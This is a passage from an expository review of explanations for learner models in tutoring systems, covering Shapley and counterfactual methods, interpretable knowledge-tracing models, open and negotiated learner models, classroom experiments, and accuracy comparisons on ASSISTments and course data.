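Changing the accuracy first raises the estimate by 0.225, and changing the hints afterwards adds 0.094. In the other order, the hints add 0.081 and the accuracy then adds 0.2375. The order matters because the model gives a small bonus for high accuracy and few hints together, and this bonus is counted towards whichever measurement changes second. The Shapley value of a measurement is its average contribution over all orders. Here it is +0.231 for accuracy and +0.0875 for hints, which add up to the gap between the estimate and the reference. A dashboard could report that the estimate is above the reference mostly because of accuracy and partly because of the low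 number of hints.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players according to rules of fairness. Calculating them directly can take a lot of computing, because the number of model runs doubles with each added measurement, from four runs for two measurements to 8,192 for thirteen. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) used thirteen measurements, including earlier accuracy, problem difficulty and time since the last practice. Its model combined up to 300 decision trees and was too complex for a person to follow, but a method called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact Shapley values quickly.

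They show such explanations for three learners on ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. The contributions are in log-odds, so a contribution of 0 leaves the odds of a right answer unchanged.

| Learner | Predicted chance of a right answer | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 answers wrong | 0.108 | accuracy on the last ten questions −1.254; earlier accuracy on this skill −1.221 |
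| All 32 answers right | 0.963 | easy problem +1.245; earlier accuracy overall +0.852 |
| 40% of 35 answers right, and improving | 0.544 | hard problem −0.815; earlier accuracy on this skill +0.356 |

The probability alone would not show some of this. The third learner's middling probability reflects a hard problem and a fairly good record on the skill, so a facilitator might see no reason to send that learner back to basics. The second learner's very high probability is due more to an easy problem than to anything the learner did. But Padi and colleagues warn against acting directly on such interpretations, which they call hypotheses about what the model has learned to respond to. They do not recommend any teaching based on them.

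### Why the split depends on the reference

How much of the estimate is due to accuracy depends on the reference it is compared with. The next table shows explanations of the same learner's estimate of 0.681 against three references.

| Reference learner | Reference estimate | Share of accuracy | Share of hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.5, 2 hints | 0.3625 | +0.231 | +0.0875 |
| Accuracy 0.8, 2 hints | 0.70 | −0.116 | +0.097 |
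| Accuracy 0, no hints | 0.40 | +0.366 | −0.084 |

When the reference is a stronger class, the explanation gives the learner's accuracy as the reason for a lower estimate, although neither the learner nor the model has changed. The third reference, with every measurement at zero, isn't neutral because it describes somebody who gets everything wrong without ever asking for help. Compared with that person, using one hint per problem counts against the learner. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that all-zero references can produce counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tables of measurements rarely offer a neutral reference.

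*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, accepts the dependence on a reference because different references answer different questions. It counts the dependence as a failure only when the person reporting the numbers does not state the reference or presents the result as the only possible one. This is reasonable for researchers, who can look the reference up. A facilitator who sees "accuracy: −0.116" on a screen, with no mention of the class behind it, could easily take it for a judgement on the learner.

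The method can use a sample of real learners instead of one reference learner, and any measurement it leaves out then needs a substitute value. One scheme combines the learner's accuracy with the hint counts of other learners drawn at random, which can produce combinations that hardly ever occur, such as perfect accuracy with six hints per problem. Another uses only the hint counts that usually go with that accuracy. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it shares credit among measurements that tend to vary together. It can even credit a measurement that the model does not use, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* demonstrates. For example, if learners who ask for many hints are also slow, it could attribute part of the estimate to speed, although none of the four rules uses speed.

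Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object to such results in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Shapley values are trusted largely because of a proof that they are the only division with certain fairness properties. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the proof does not settle which version to use, since the versions in use give very different answers. They prefer a version with a single explicit reference, as used in the worked split. In that version, a measurement that the model ignores always gets zero, because swapping it does not change the model's output.

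Even with an agreed reference, the split does not show the rule behind it. A straight-line model with no rules could start from 0.3625, add 1.156 for each unit of accuracy above 0.5 and subtract 0.0875 for each hint above two. For the example learner, it would give the same estimate and exactly the same split as the four rules. But for a learner with an accuracy of 0.7 and six hints per problem, it would give 0.24 while the rules give 0.40, because the rules ignore hints beyond the fourth. A facilitator who has seen only the split cannot predict how either model would treat the next learner, or find the rules' output of 0.5 for high accuracy and many hints, which teachers might well dispute.

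### Counterfactual explanations and KTCF

A learner is likely to care less about shares than about what would change the result. A counterfactual explanation describes a change, usually the smallest one, that would have made the model give a different output, and it needs no reference learner.

In *KTCF*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) applied the idea to deep knowledge tracing. In their example, the network gives a student working through decimal arithmetic a 0.34 chance of success on decimal division. They think the student wants to know how to raise that prediction, rather than which parts of the record the network relied on.

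KTCF starts from a record of right and wrong answers for which the network predicts a wrong answer on a target skill. It then searches for an altered record that would lead the network to predict a right answer. The search gradually reduces the sum of three penalties: one for a low predicted chance of success, one for each answer changed, and one for changing answers on skills far from the target on a map of 1,175 related skills. It may only change wrong answers to right ones, since no teacher would advise a learner to start getting something wrong. A second program puts the skills whose answers changed in an order that keeps the steps between related skills short and ends at the target. The learner receives this list as a practice plan.

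Kim and colleagues tested KTCF on 200 learner histories from a large set of mathematics records, all from students who had got more than 45% of their answers wrong. They compared it with two general-purpose methods, Wachter and DiCE.

| Method | Found a record that changed the prediction | Answers changed, on average | Share of changes that turned a right answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTCF (best version) | 93% | 50 | 0% |
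| DiCE | 88% | 76 | 50% |
| Wachter | 72.5% | 67 | 62% |

In one case, the target was telling leap years from ordinary years. KTCF returned five skills, including counting multiples, working with remainders and calendar cycles, and a teacher could see why each was relevant. The other two methods returned 14 and 20 entries, including magic squares and treemaps.

The 93% figure measures how often the network's prediction changed after KTCF edited the record. It does not measure learning, and Kim and colleagues have not yet run a study with users. Fifty answers are a quarter of the average record, so the "smallest change" is often a large one. Learners who follow the plan also cannot change their old wrong answers. They can only add new right answers to the end of the record, and the network may respond differently to that record than to the one KTCF constructed.

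### A true explanation that is bad advice

On the example learner, a counterfactual can be worked out by hand. Suppose that the mastery threshold is 0.7, so that the estimate of 0.681 falls just short. With an accuracy of 0.7, the four rules simplify to

estimate = 0.4 + 0.375 × FEW

The estimate reaches 0.7 when FEW is 0.8, which corresponds to 0.8 hints per problem. The explanation would read, "If you had asked for 0.8 hints per problem instead of 1, you would have mastered this skill."

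This is exactly true of the model, but it is poor advice, because the learner can follow it by skipping two hints in every ten problems. The estimate then crosses the threshold and the tutor stops teaching the skill, though the learner knows no more than before. The advice may also fail to raise the estimate. The calculation holds accuracy at 0.7, but a learner who goes without hints may make more mistakes. If accuracy fell to 0.68, the estimate would be 0.676, lower than at the start.

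KTCF's ban on impossible changes would not have caught this, since asking for fewer hints is easy. The rules treat few hints as a sign of knowledge, but a learner can ask for fewer hints without knowing more. Someone therefore has to decide which measurements a counterfactual may change, and that takes a view about learning which the explaining method cannot supply. If the designer allows only accuracy to change, the counterfactual is an accuracy of about 0.716 with the same number of hints. The resulting advice, to get slightly more answers right, is harmless but not very informative.

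A reader could draw the same bad advice from the rules, but would also see which rule was responsible and could dispute it. The sentence about 0.8 hints reads instead as a finding about the learner. Post-hoc explanations can mislead in this way even when they are faithful to the model, and their faithfulness needs separate tests.

People may still welcome these explanations. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2024 study by Lu and others used Shapley values to explain a tracing network's output, in messages that named a weak skill and the other skills that had influenced the result. The explanations increased students' and teachers' knowledge and their trust in the system, though more trust is beneficial only if the model is trustworthy.

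### Neural models with readable parts

Some designers try to keep the network but build in a part that people can read. The explanation then comes from the model's own numbers, so no second method is needed to estimate them.

*RegKT* (Girard, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) takes its readable part from item response theory, a standard model in educational testing. The model gives each learner an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. The researchers first fit this simple model to the training data to get one ability value per student. They then train a deep knowledge tracing network with an extra output, an ability value calculated from the hidden state after every answer. A training penalty pulls the network's last ability value for each student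 towards the value from the simple model. The designer sets the weight of the penalty, and at zero the network is ordinary deep knowledge tracing.

A teacher can plot these values as a learning curve and see whether the model's estimate of a student's ability is rising. Even with the penalty, RegKT predicted slightly better than the ordinary network on all five data sets, two of them artificial. However, training ties only the last value to anything outside the network, so the earlier points on the curve are whatever the hidden state produces. The network also calculates its predictions directly from the hidden state, not from the ability value. The curve could therefore rise while the network predicted that the student would answer wrongly, for reasons that do not appear on the curve.

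PLKT instead makes the evidence readable. It represents each past answer by a set of Beta distributions, which are probability curves from 0 to 1. These curves can express uncertainty as well as a level. For example, two curves may both centre on 0.8, one broad after a few answers and one narrow after many. PLKT combines the curves for each run of answers and measures how closely the result resembles the pattern for a right answer to the next question and the pattern for a wrong one. It then weighs the runs and compares the two totals.

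The readable result is a list of runs with their weights. For one learner about to do a counting exercise, Wu and colleagues found high weights on earlier right answers in addition and subtraction and on two addition exercises in a row, and low weights on wrong answers in geometry. A facilitator could check such a list against common sense. The curves are less helpful, since there are hundreds per answer and none stands for a named skill. The "logical conjunction" that joins them is a weighted average whose weights come from another small network. This is very different from the AND of a fuzzy rule, where a reader can multiply two degrees to get the firing strength.

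Explicit rules can also go inside the network. In *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two rules to a recurrent network and trained it on the mathematics work of Estonian sixth-graders. Two right answers in a row count as a sign of mastery, and three wrong answers on the same skill or quiz count as a sign of non-mastery. Training sets how much each rule affects the prediction. Each prediction comes with a diagram showing three routes from the learner's answers to the output: the recurrent network, the rules, and an averaged summary of the learner's earlier work on the same skill or quiz.

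Hooshyar and colleagues measured how much the rules and the summary contributed. The summary was used most often (284 times, against 219 for the mastery rule and 49 for the non-mastery rule) and had the strongest average activation. They conclude that the model relies primarily on the summary, although it is especially sensitive to the non-mastery rule when that rule applies. The summary is an average of lists of numbers learned in training, and a teacher could not say what it means. A facilitator can therefore read the rules but, for most predictions, will follow the diagram to something they cannot interpret.

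The model in *DIKT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a facilitator would ask for because, unlike RegKT, it calculates its predictions from the readable numbers. It keeps a value between 0 and 1 for every skill, turns it into a chance of success on each skill that an exercise needs, and multiplies these chances. If an exercise needs fractions and ratios, and the chances are 0.9 and 0.5, the prediction is 0.45 and ratios are the obvious obstacle. A user can also raise the value for ratios and see how the prediction changes. The researchers describe this what-if function as a way of probing the model, and they do not claim that it shows what teaching ratios would achieve. A neural network still produces the skill values, and multiplying the chances assumes that strength in one skill never makes up for weakness in another.

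*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) proposes ReasonKT, in which a language model first describes what the learner probably understands and which misconceptions or gaps remain, then predicts the next answer. A teacher can read this description without training and dispute it in the same terms. However, Hooshyar and colleagues caution against treating the explanations such models generate as faithful accounts of how they reached a decision. A model could write that a learner confuses numerators with denominators and still base its prediction on the learner's last three marks.

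## The case for judging a learner model by what people can do with it

When a language model writes that a learner confuses numerators with denominators, a teacher who has watched the learner get it right on paper may know that this is wrong. Researchers who work on open learner models would ask whether the teacher can correct the record. Some open learner models let learners or teachers question or change the estimates as well as see them. On this view, an explanation is useful when it lets somebody correct the record, change a plan or study differently, whatever kind of model produced the estimate.

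Suppose a girl's older brother did last night's ten fractions exercises on her account. The model's estimate of her skill rises, and the tutor stops teaching her fractions. If the model consists of readable rules, her teacher can trace the rise to ten right answers, and every step of the arithmetic will be correct. If it is a neural network, her teacher may be able to use a Shapley explanation to correctly trace the rise to the same answers. Neither explanation helps unless someone who knows about the brother can delete those answers, and a plain list of last night's work with a delete button would be enough for that.

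Bull (2016), in *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models*, argues that learners who interact directly with their model give it further data, which helps to keep it accurate. Supporters also expect learners to benefit from checking the model. Bull and Kay (2013), in *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*, link open models to metacognition, which means thinking about and steering one's own learning. To decide whether an estimate of 0.68 is fair, a learner must first consider what they can and cannot do.

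People may also come to understand a system by experimenting with it. Joarder and Chatti (2026), in *Human-Centred Development of Indicators for Self-Service Learning Analytics*, call this transparency through exploration, as opposed to transparency through explanation. Their tool lets students and teachers build their own charts of learning data, choosing the data and the method of analysis. Interviews with 15 users suggested that this control improved trust and acceptance. However, the tool is meant for people who already know some data analysis, and many facilitators do not.

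The kind of model matters more for some actions than for others. Anyone can delete the brother's answers without knowing how the model works, but a facilitator who plans a lesson around the stated cause of a low estimate needs a faithful explanation. Language models make this problem more pressing. The announcement of the AIED workshop *Open Learner Models in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) warns that their accounts of a learner can be fluent but wrong. It also asks what it means for learners to contest a representation they cannot inspect.

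### Which question an explanation answers

Zapata-Rivera and Arslan list common questions from teachers and learners and rate how explainable a model must be to answer each. "What are my students' strengths and weaknesses?" requires low to medium explainability. "How reliable are the estimates?", "What should I do next?" and a learner's question about whether they can supply more evidence require medium to high explainability. So even within this tradition, the model's workings matter for some purposes.

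The table sorts explanations in a similar way. Its answers are for the learner from the four-rule example, again with a mastery threshold of 0.7.

| Question | Answer for this learner | What the learner can do | What a facilitator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system observe? | 70% of recent answers right, one hint per problem | Point out work that is missing or that somebody else did | Add or strike out evidence |
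| What did it infer? | An estimate of 0.681, just short of mastery | Compare it with their own judgement and choose a skill to practise | Decide whom to see first |
| Why? | The rule for high accuracy and few hints contributed 0.506 | Object that they use hints to check their work | Dispute the rule, or discount it for this learner |
| What would change it? | An accuracy of about 0.716 with the same use of hints | Plan the next tasks | Judge whether that change would reflect learning |
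| How sure is it? | The model has no answer | Ask for more questions before accepting the result | Set a short test by hand |

The last row counts against the readable model. Its rules give the same estimate to a learner with 7 right answers out of 10 as to one with 70 out of 100, although the second estimate rests on far more evidence. A facilitator deciding whether 0.681 is close enough to 0.7 would want to know how much evidence is behind it. Some neural models can express this kind of uncertainty, as PLKT does with its broad and narrow curves, though their estimates are harder to explain. A facilitator can answer the question in the first row with any system that keeps a log.

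### From viewing to negotiating

The least open of these systems only let learners view their model. Long and Aleven worked on Lynnette, an equation tutor that shows students their mastery of each skill. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) cites this work as evidence that showing learners their estimates can improve learning. It also cites a preliminary evaluation of a job interview coaching program, in which the open model seemed to improve adolescents' self-perception and interview skills.

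Other systems let learners ask the model questions. In *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery*, Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2024) designed a mock-up based on Lynnette. Bars showed the Bayesian knowledge tracing estimate for each skill and turned gold at 0.95. Students could also ask how the bars would change if they got every step of the next problem right, got every step wrong, or did as well as usual. Six middle-school students tried the designs in one-hour interviews. Both displays used the same estimates, but students tended to pick their weakest skills when they saw only the bars, while the what-if view drew them towards skills they were about to master. Six interviews about a mock-up are not enough to tell which choice of skills teaches more.

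Ooge and Verbert (2024), in *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, showed learners a similar view before a whole series of exercises, so that they could set the difficulty and see the effect in advance. Adolescents, teachers and other specialists liked it in four qualitative studies, mainly because they thought it could motivate learners.

An editable model lets learners change the estimate itself. Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023), in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, added this to Wiski, a Belgian mathematics platform. Wiski uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each learner and each exercise has a rating, and the gap between the two gives the chance of a right answer:

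chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((exercise rating − learner rating) / 400))

After each answer, the learner's rating changes by 160 × (result − chance), where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the chance is the estimated probability of a right answer. Wiski tries to select exercises on which the chance is about 0.7, so a right answer adds about 48 points and a wrong one removes about 112. After every two exercises, learners could move a slider to raise or lower their rating by up to 10%. For a learner rated 1500, that is up to 150 points, about as much as three right answers add.

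Ooge and colleagues randomly assigned 76 students aged 12 to 17 to have no slider, the slider alone, or the slider with a chart of how their rating had changed, and analysed 71 complete responses. The slider alone made no difference to trust. Students who also saw the chart rated their trust 0.78 points higher on a seven-point scale than either of the other groups, and they found the platform more transparent. But most of them had seen their rating go up, so some of the extra trust may have been a response to that rise. The experiment covered six exercises per student and did not measure learning.

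In a negotiated model, the learner and the system can disagree and follow a procedure to settle it. In the xOLM system, a learner's challenge succeeds if the two sides cannot agree. In EI-OSM, which Zapata-Rivera helped to build, the student and the teacher argue from evidence, and the teacher decides if they cannot agree. Teachers had mixed feelings about claims that students made without evidence, but thought such claims could be a useful start to a conversation. A persuadable model is a simpler version, in which learners propose a change that takes effect only if the system agrees.

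Learners are not always happier with more control over the model. Ooge and colleagues cite a study by Mabbott and Bull in which learners were less comfortable with full control than with only making suggestions. Conati and colleagues also mention anecdotal evidence that students trusted a system more when they could not change its assessment. Perhaps they suspected that an assessment they could change had little value.

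### Experiments that gave learners explanations

Students' opinions of explanations are easier to collect than evidence that explanations help. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a survey that asked students to rate explanations of predicted course results, including on whether the explanations helped them decide how to improve. The explanations concerned six sampled students, so most raters were judging advice meant for someone else. A few experiments have instead tested what learners do and learn after receiving an explanation.

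Conati and colleagues studied the ACSP applet, which teaches university students an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, puzzles in which several values must fit together. Putnam and Conati (2019), in *Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, had asked students what explanations, if any, they would want from such a system. The applet's learner model estimates how students are working, using rules drawn from the records of 110 earlier students. The rules link habits, such as frequently resetting the problem, to higher or lower learning. For higher and lower learning separately, the applet adds up the weights of the rules that match a student's behaviour and divides by the total weight of the rules in that group. One explanation page shows a student who matched 432 of 1,383 points for lower learning, a score of 0.31, and none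 of the 376 points for higher learning. The applet then advised resetting less often, the highest-ranked of three possible hints.

A student who clicked "Why am I delivered this hint?" could read up to six pages about this calculation. The researchers recruited 72 students, left out 25 who had received no hints, and compared 24 who had opened the explanations with 17 who had received hints without explanations. Students with explanations made 49% of the possible improvement from pre-test to post-test, and those without made 45%, a difference well within chance. Students with explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again, but they were not significantly more likely to say they understood why they got the hints.

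The gain in trust is also less certain than it looks. The analysis excluded another six students who could have opened the explanations but never did. One of them said that the hint had not been useful, so the explanation would probably be no better. The exclusion therefore removed at least one student with a low opinion of the hints from the group offered explanations, while any such students in the other group were still counted.

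About two thirds of students' page views went to the two pages explaining why they had received the hint and why the model predicted low learning. Nobody opened the page on how the applet ranked the hints, but that page was the hardest to reach.

The average combined opposite trends, since less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations and more conscientious students tended to learn less. Students who enjoy mental effort less also paid less attention to the explanations. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, therefore recruited students who scored low on both traits. For one group, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message discouraged them from closing it within 27 seconds. The control group had to click for explanations, as before.

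The first group spent about 34 seconds per hint looking at explanations, against 7 seconds in the control group, and reported understanding the hints better. It achieved 70% of the possible improvement, against 20% in the control group. This is the best evidence that explaining a tutor's hints can improve learning, but the gap is suspiciously large for a comparison of 20 students with 16. The control group did much worse than the students without explanations in the earlier experiment, though that experiment did not select students by personality. The first group's hints were also larger and a different colour, so some of the benefit may have come from students noticing the hints. Across the whole sample, students who looked at explanations for longer tended to learn more, but two of those who looked longest learned very little.

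Hostetter, Conati and colleagues (2023), in *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent*, tested much shorter explanations in Pyrenees, a tutor for probability. Before most problems, students choose to solve the problem alone, solve it with the tutor or read a worked example. The tutor sometimes suggests a different choice, using a policy that a deep neural network learned from the records of 1,148 students. One group received these suggestions with a one-sentence reason, one received them without reasons and one received no suggestions. The scores are averages out of 1 on the same kinds of problem before and after training.

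| Group | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with reasons | 39 | 0.731 | 0.814 |
| Suggestions only | 56 | 0.767 | 0.792 |
| No suggestions | 49 | 0.753 | 0.763 |

Only the group given reasons improved significantly, and it spent no more time on the problems than the other groups. Its relative gain was also significantly larger than either other group's. When the researchers included six harder problems, its advantage over the group without suggestions fell just short of significance.

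The suggestions came from a black-box model and had no measurable benefit unless they included a reason, which supports the third view. But the tutor tailored the reasons to the student instead of simply reporting what had driven the suggestion. It used a second network to predict whether a student mainly wanted to learn or to finish efficiently, so two students could get the same suggestion for different stated reasons. The reasons may have worked by persuading students to follow good advice, in which case they might persuade students to follow bad advice just as well. The experiment also had no group in which everyone got a standard reason, so it cannot show whether the tailoring mattered.

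*Explainable AI as an Interactional Resource* (Chen, 2026) reports the newest trial, which randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to learn the programming language R with no AI help, with an AI that gave only answers, or with an AI that explained its answers in steps. After three half-hour sessions, the group given explanations did better on a test of understanding than both other groups, and the group given only answers did no better than the group without AI. These results are preliminary, and the explanations were about R, for instance why an average fails when a value is missing, not about the system's view of the learner. They show that explanations can help learners understand a subject. There is much less evidence on whether learners benefit from an explanation of how the system estimated their own skill.

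### Inflated, gamed and discouraging estimates

When students on Wiski could edit their estimates, they mostly did not overrate themselves. They often raised their rating after doing well, and rarely after doing badly. But nothing depended on the rating, and Ooge and colleagues warn that students might act differently if it counted towards an assessment. They could lower it to get easy exercises and a high success rate, or raise it to impress an inattentive teacher.

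The harm an inflated estimate does depends on how the system uses it. Suppose a learner whose true level is 1500 pushes the rating up to 1650. Wiski would then choose exercises rated about 1503, expecting a 0.7 chance of success when the real chance is about 0.5. The learner would lose 33 points per exercise on average at first, and about half the excess would be gone after three exercises. A tutor with a mastery threshold has no such correction, because once the inflated estimate crosses the threshold, practice on the skill stops and the tutor no longer collects the evidence that would have exposed the error. Zapata-Rivera and Arslan suggest that systems keep separate views of the learner to capture the perspectives of teachers and learners. The system could then record a learner's claim alongside its own estimate without replacing that estimate.

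Honest learners can also make bad corrections. When a researcher secretly planted errors in learners' editable models, most participants corrected the misconceptions wrongly attributed to them, but none correctly edited the false claims about what they knew.

Learners can also game a model that they can view but not change. The ACSP applet's rule about resetting is based on a pattern among earlier students, and a student who resets less often to satisfy the rule has not necessarily thought any harder. Of the six students Borchers and colleagues interviewed, one was drawn to skills just short of mastery and another to skills already mastered, because they would be easiest. Four often made choices to keep their bars from falling, and in simulations by Noh and colleagues this habit led to the most unnecessary practice. One of the six wanted the tutor to step in when someone picks sums like 1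 + 1.

Discouragement is harder to prevent through design, because an accurate estimate can discourage a learner who understands it perfectly well. The same student said that after a predicted fall they would "never select that [skill] again", since it "shows you suck at something". Another worried about going down to zero after a bad assignment. On Wiski, a student called the chart handy "to see how bad you are at maths". Ooge and colleagues recommend showing such changes rarely enough to protect motivation but often enough to catch a problem, with alerts that prompt the learner to ask a teacher for help and may also notify the teacher.

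## Whether black-box models are more accurate, and whether their explanations are faithful

A learner can move a slider or watch a bar without knowing how the platform calculates the estimate, but the designer has to choose a model for it. That choice depends partly on whether black-box models predict better than readable ones and whether post-hoc explanations are faithful, both of which researchers can test.

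### Accuracy when models receive the same information

Researchers usually compare learner models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a model that ranks every right answer above every wrong one scores 1.

Early comparisons gave deep knowledge tracing (DKT) a large lead over Bayesian knowledge tracing, but part of that lead came from a fault in the records. By 2020 researchers had also found that logistic regression, a much simpler method, could match deep models on several data sets when given well-chosen measurements. A better score could therefore reflect either the type of model or the information it received.

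Padi and colleagues tried to separate the two. They used two sets of ASSISTments records. The larger, from 2012, holds about 2.57 million answers by 18,022 students on 265 skills, and the smaller, from 2009, holds 241,212 answers by 2,062 students on 107 skills. They tested each model on students whose records had played no part in its training. Their set of up to 300 decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, received thirteen measurements for each answer:

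- the learner's earlier results, as accuracy on the skill, number of attempts at the skill, accuracy overall and accuracy on the last ten questions;
- how often other students got the same problem right, and how often they got the skill right;
- the time the learner took on the current question, and the average time on recent ones;
- the time since the last question, and since the last question on the same skill;
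- the learner's position in the whole record, in the current session and in the series of sessions.

Padi and colleagues compared these boosted trees with four deep models. DKT and SAKT receive only the skill and whether each answer was right. SAKT weighs each earlier answer by its relevance to the next question, a technique called attention, and has no hidden state. AKT and SimpleKT also use attention, but they receive the identity of each problem too.

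| Model | Information it received | AUC, 2012 records | AUC, 2009 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | Skills and right or wrong answers | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| SAKT | Skills and right or wrong answers | 0.680 | 0.693 |
| Boosted trees | Five measurements derived from skills and answers | 0.697 | 0.717 |
| AKT | Skills, answers and problems | 0.690 | 0.703 |
| SimpleKT | Skills, answers and problems | 0.690 | 0.701 |
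| DKT with added measurements | All thirteen | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| Logistic regression | All thirteen | 0.756 | 0.754 |
| Boosted trees | All thirteen | 0.777 | 0.786 |

Given the same information, the trees and DKT tie, with a difference of 0.003 on each data set, or three pairs of answers in a thousand. The trees do better only when they also receive the times and difficulties. The time taken on the current question is known only after the learner has answered, so a tutor could not use it to choose a task. Without it, the trees still score 0.771 and 0.775.

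DKT gained little from the extra measurements, but this is weak evidence against neural networks. Padi and colleagues deliberately used a simple method to feed in the measurements and did not tune any of the models. They also note that the trees' best scores are comparable to published results for deep models.

The comparison between trees and DKT matters less to the dispute about readability than the result for logistic regression, because nobody can follow 300 trees either. Logistic regression works much like performance factors analysis, and anyone can inspect its weights. It beat every deep model in the table and scored 0.021 and 0.032 below the trees, so it ranked two or three fewer pairs correctly in every hundred, a small loss of accuracy for a readable formula. The weights may still be hard to interpret, because several of the thirteen measurements overlap. In the 2012 records, for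 instance, a learner's position in the record and the session number rise almost in step (a rank correlation of 0.92), so training can divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily. The comparison did not include Bayesian knowledge tracing or fuzzy rules.

### How duplicated rows inflated the scores

The 2009 records had a fault that raised the scores of many earlier models. If a question practised two skills, such as fractions and ratios, the file listed the student's answer twice, once for each skill. A program that read the file row by row treated these as two questions, so by the second row it had already seen the answer it had to predict.

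The data had 459,208 rows with a skill label, and 176,103 of them were repeats. Accuracy on the last ten questions, used alone, predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.965 on the repeats and 0.674 on the first copies. Xiong and others had documented the problem years earlier and shown that removing the repeats lowered DKT's score from about 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.75.

An earlier version of the paper by Padi and colleagues used the faulty file. After rebuilding the data, they withdrew a claim that their trees beat the deep models by 7.7 to 9.7 points. The repair also changed the explanations. Accuracy on the last ten questions had the largest average Shapley value of the thirteen measurements before the repair but ranked fifth after it. They had originally grouped this measurement with the spacing of practice, and so had concluded that spacing dominated the model's predictions in the 2009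 records. They withdrew that conclusion and the advice on spaced review based on it.

The original explanation was arguably faithful, since the model did rely heavily on that measurement. The error was in the model, which had learned something false about students. A faithful explanation can help an expert notice this kind of error, but a teacher who saw only "recent practice matters most" would have had no reason to doubt it.

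### Comparisons on school and university courses

Dai, Flanagan and Ogata (2026), in *What's more important when developing math recommender systems*, found a much larger loss of accuracy from using a readable model. Their data covered a year in which 270 students at a Japanese high school made 27,431 attempts at 1,919 mathematics questions and reported for themselves whether they had succeeded.

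The readable model estimates a student's understanding of each concept from a weighted average of results on questions that involve it, then uses these estimates to predict the result on a new question. In one example, a student with estimates of 0.28 for inequalities and 0.18 for parabolas has a predicted 0.20 chance of correctly answering a question that needs both. The black-box model, matrix factorization, describes each student and each question by five unnamed numbers, fitted to the known results. A hybrid model keeps the named concepts and uses unnamed numbers to improve the estimates for concepts that a student has rarely or never attempted.

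The readable model had an AUC of 0.639, the best hybrid 0.692 and the best black-box model 0.799. But the readable model was a weak baseline. It does not fit any weights to the students' results, and a program chose its concepts by counting words in the questions and solutions, which misses skills that the text does not name. Its root-mean-square error (0.508) was larger than that of a model that always predicted 0.5. The black-box model also gained 0.027 from two readable additions, a general ability for each student and a difficulty for each question. A readable model with those two values might have closed part of the gap, but Dai and colleagues did not test one.

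Dai and colleagues also asked 18 graduates to read the explanations, and 12 gave usable ratings. These 12 rated the readable model as the hardest to understand but as more useful for learning mathematics than the black-box model, whose explanation could only refer to "factor 1" and "factor 2". The researchers suggest that the black-box explanation felt easier because it left out the difficult parts.

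Researchers have mostly used neuro-fuzzy systems for a different task, predicting whether a student will pass a whole course. In *Explainable Fuzzy Models for Learning Analytics*, Casalino, Castellano and Zaza (2023) trained one on the Open University's records of students' clicks in its online learning environment. They reduced the number of measurements to balance accuracy against readability, and report that the system predicted outcomes effectively and explained them in fuzzy rules. Effective prediction does not by itself show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using rules.

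*Fuzzy Hoeffding Decision Trees for Learning Analytics*, by Casalino, Ducange and colleagues, uses Open University data to compare an ordinary decision tree with fuzzy trees that learn rules from one semester after another. In the first semester tested, a fuzzy tree with three sets per measurement scored an AUC of only 0.634, against 0.807 for the ordinary tree. By the last semester, with more data, it scored 0.903 with 19 endpoints, and the ordinary tree scored 0.892 with 362. One of the fuzzy tree's rules predicts that a man who has taken few assessments will fail, but that a woman who has taken equally few will pass if she uses the forum a lot. A course team could see this use of gender in the short list of rules and object to it, but could not see it from an accuracy score.

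In *Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy, Krco and colleagues, 2022), neural networks did much better than simpler models at predicting who would pass online courses run by EPFL, a Swiss university, from 42 measurements of study behaviour per week. On the course used to choose a design, recurrent networks had a balanced accuracy 26.8% higher on average than traditional methods such as logistic regression. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of passing students and the share of failing students classified correctly.) A network may learn more from the order of events over many weeks than from thirteen ready-made summaries. However, Swamy and colleagues had first used logistic regression on the grades from the first two weeks to set aside students who were almost certain to fail, about 56,000 of the 75,992, so the simple model had already classified nearly three quarters of them.

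### What a good prediction score leaves out

A good score for predicting the next answer is only indirect evidence that a system decides well what to teach and when to stop. Neither Padi and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues compared their estimates with a later test. Corbett and Anderson did so for their Lisp tutor, and found that students with the same estimate did not all do equally well on the test. The Open University and EPFL models predict a later result, but for a whole course, so a tutor cannot use them to judge whether a learner can divide fractions.

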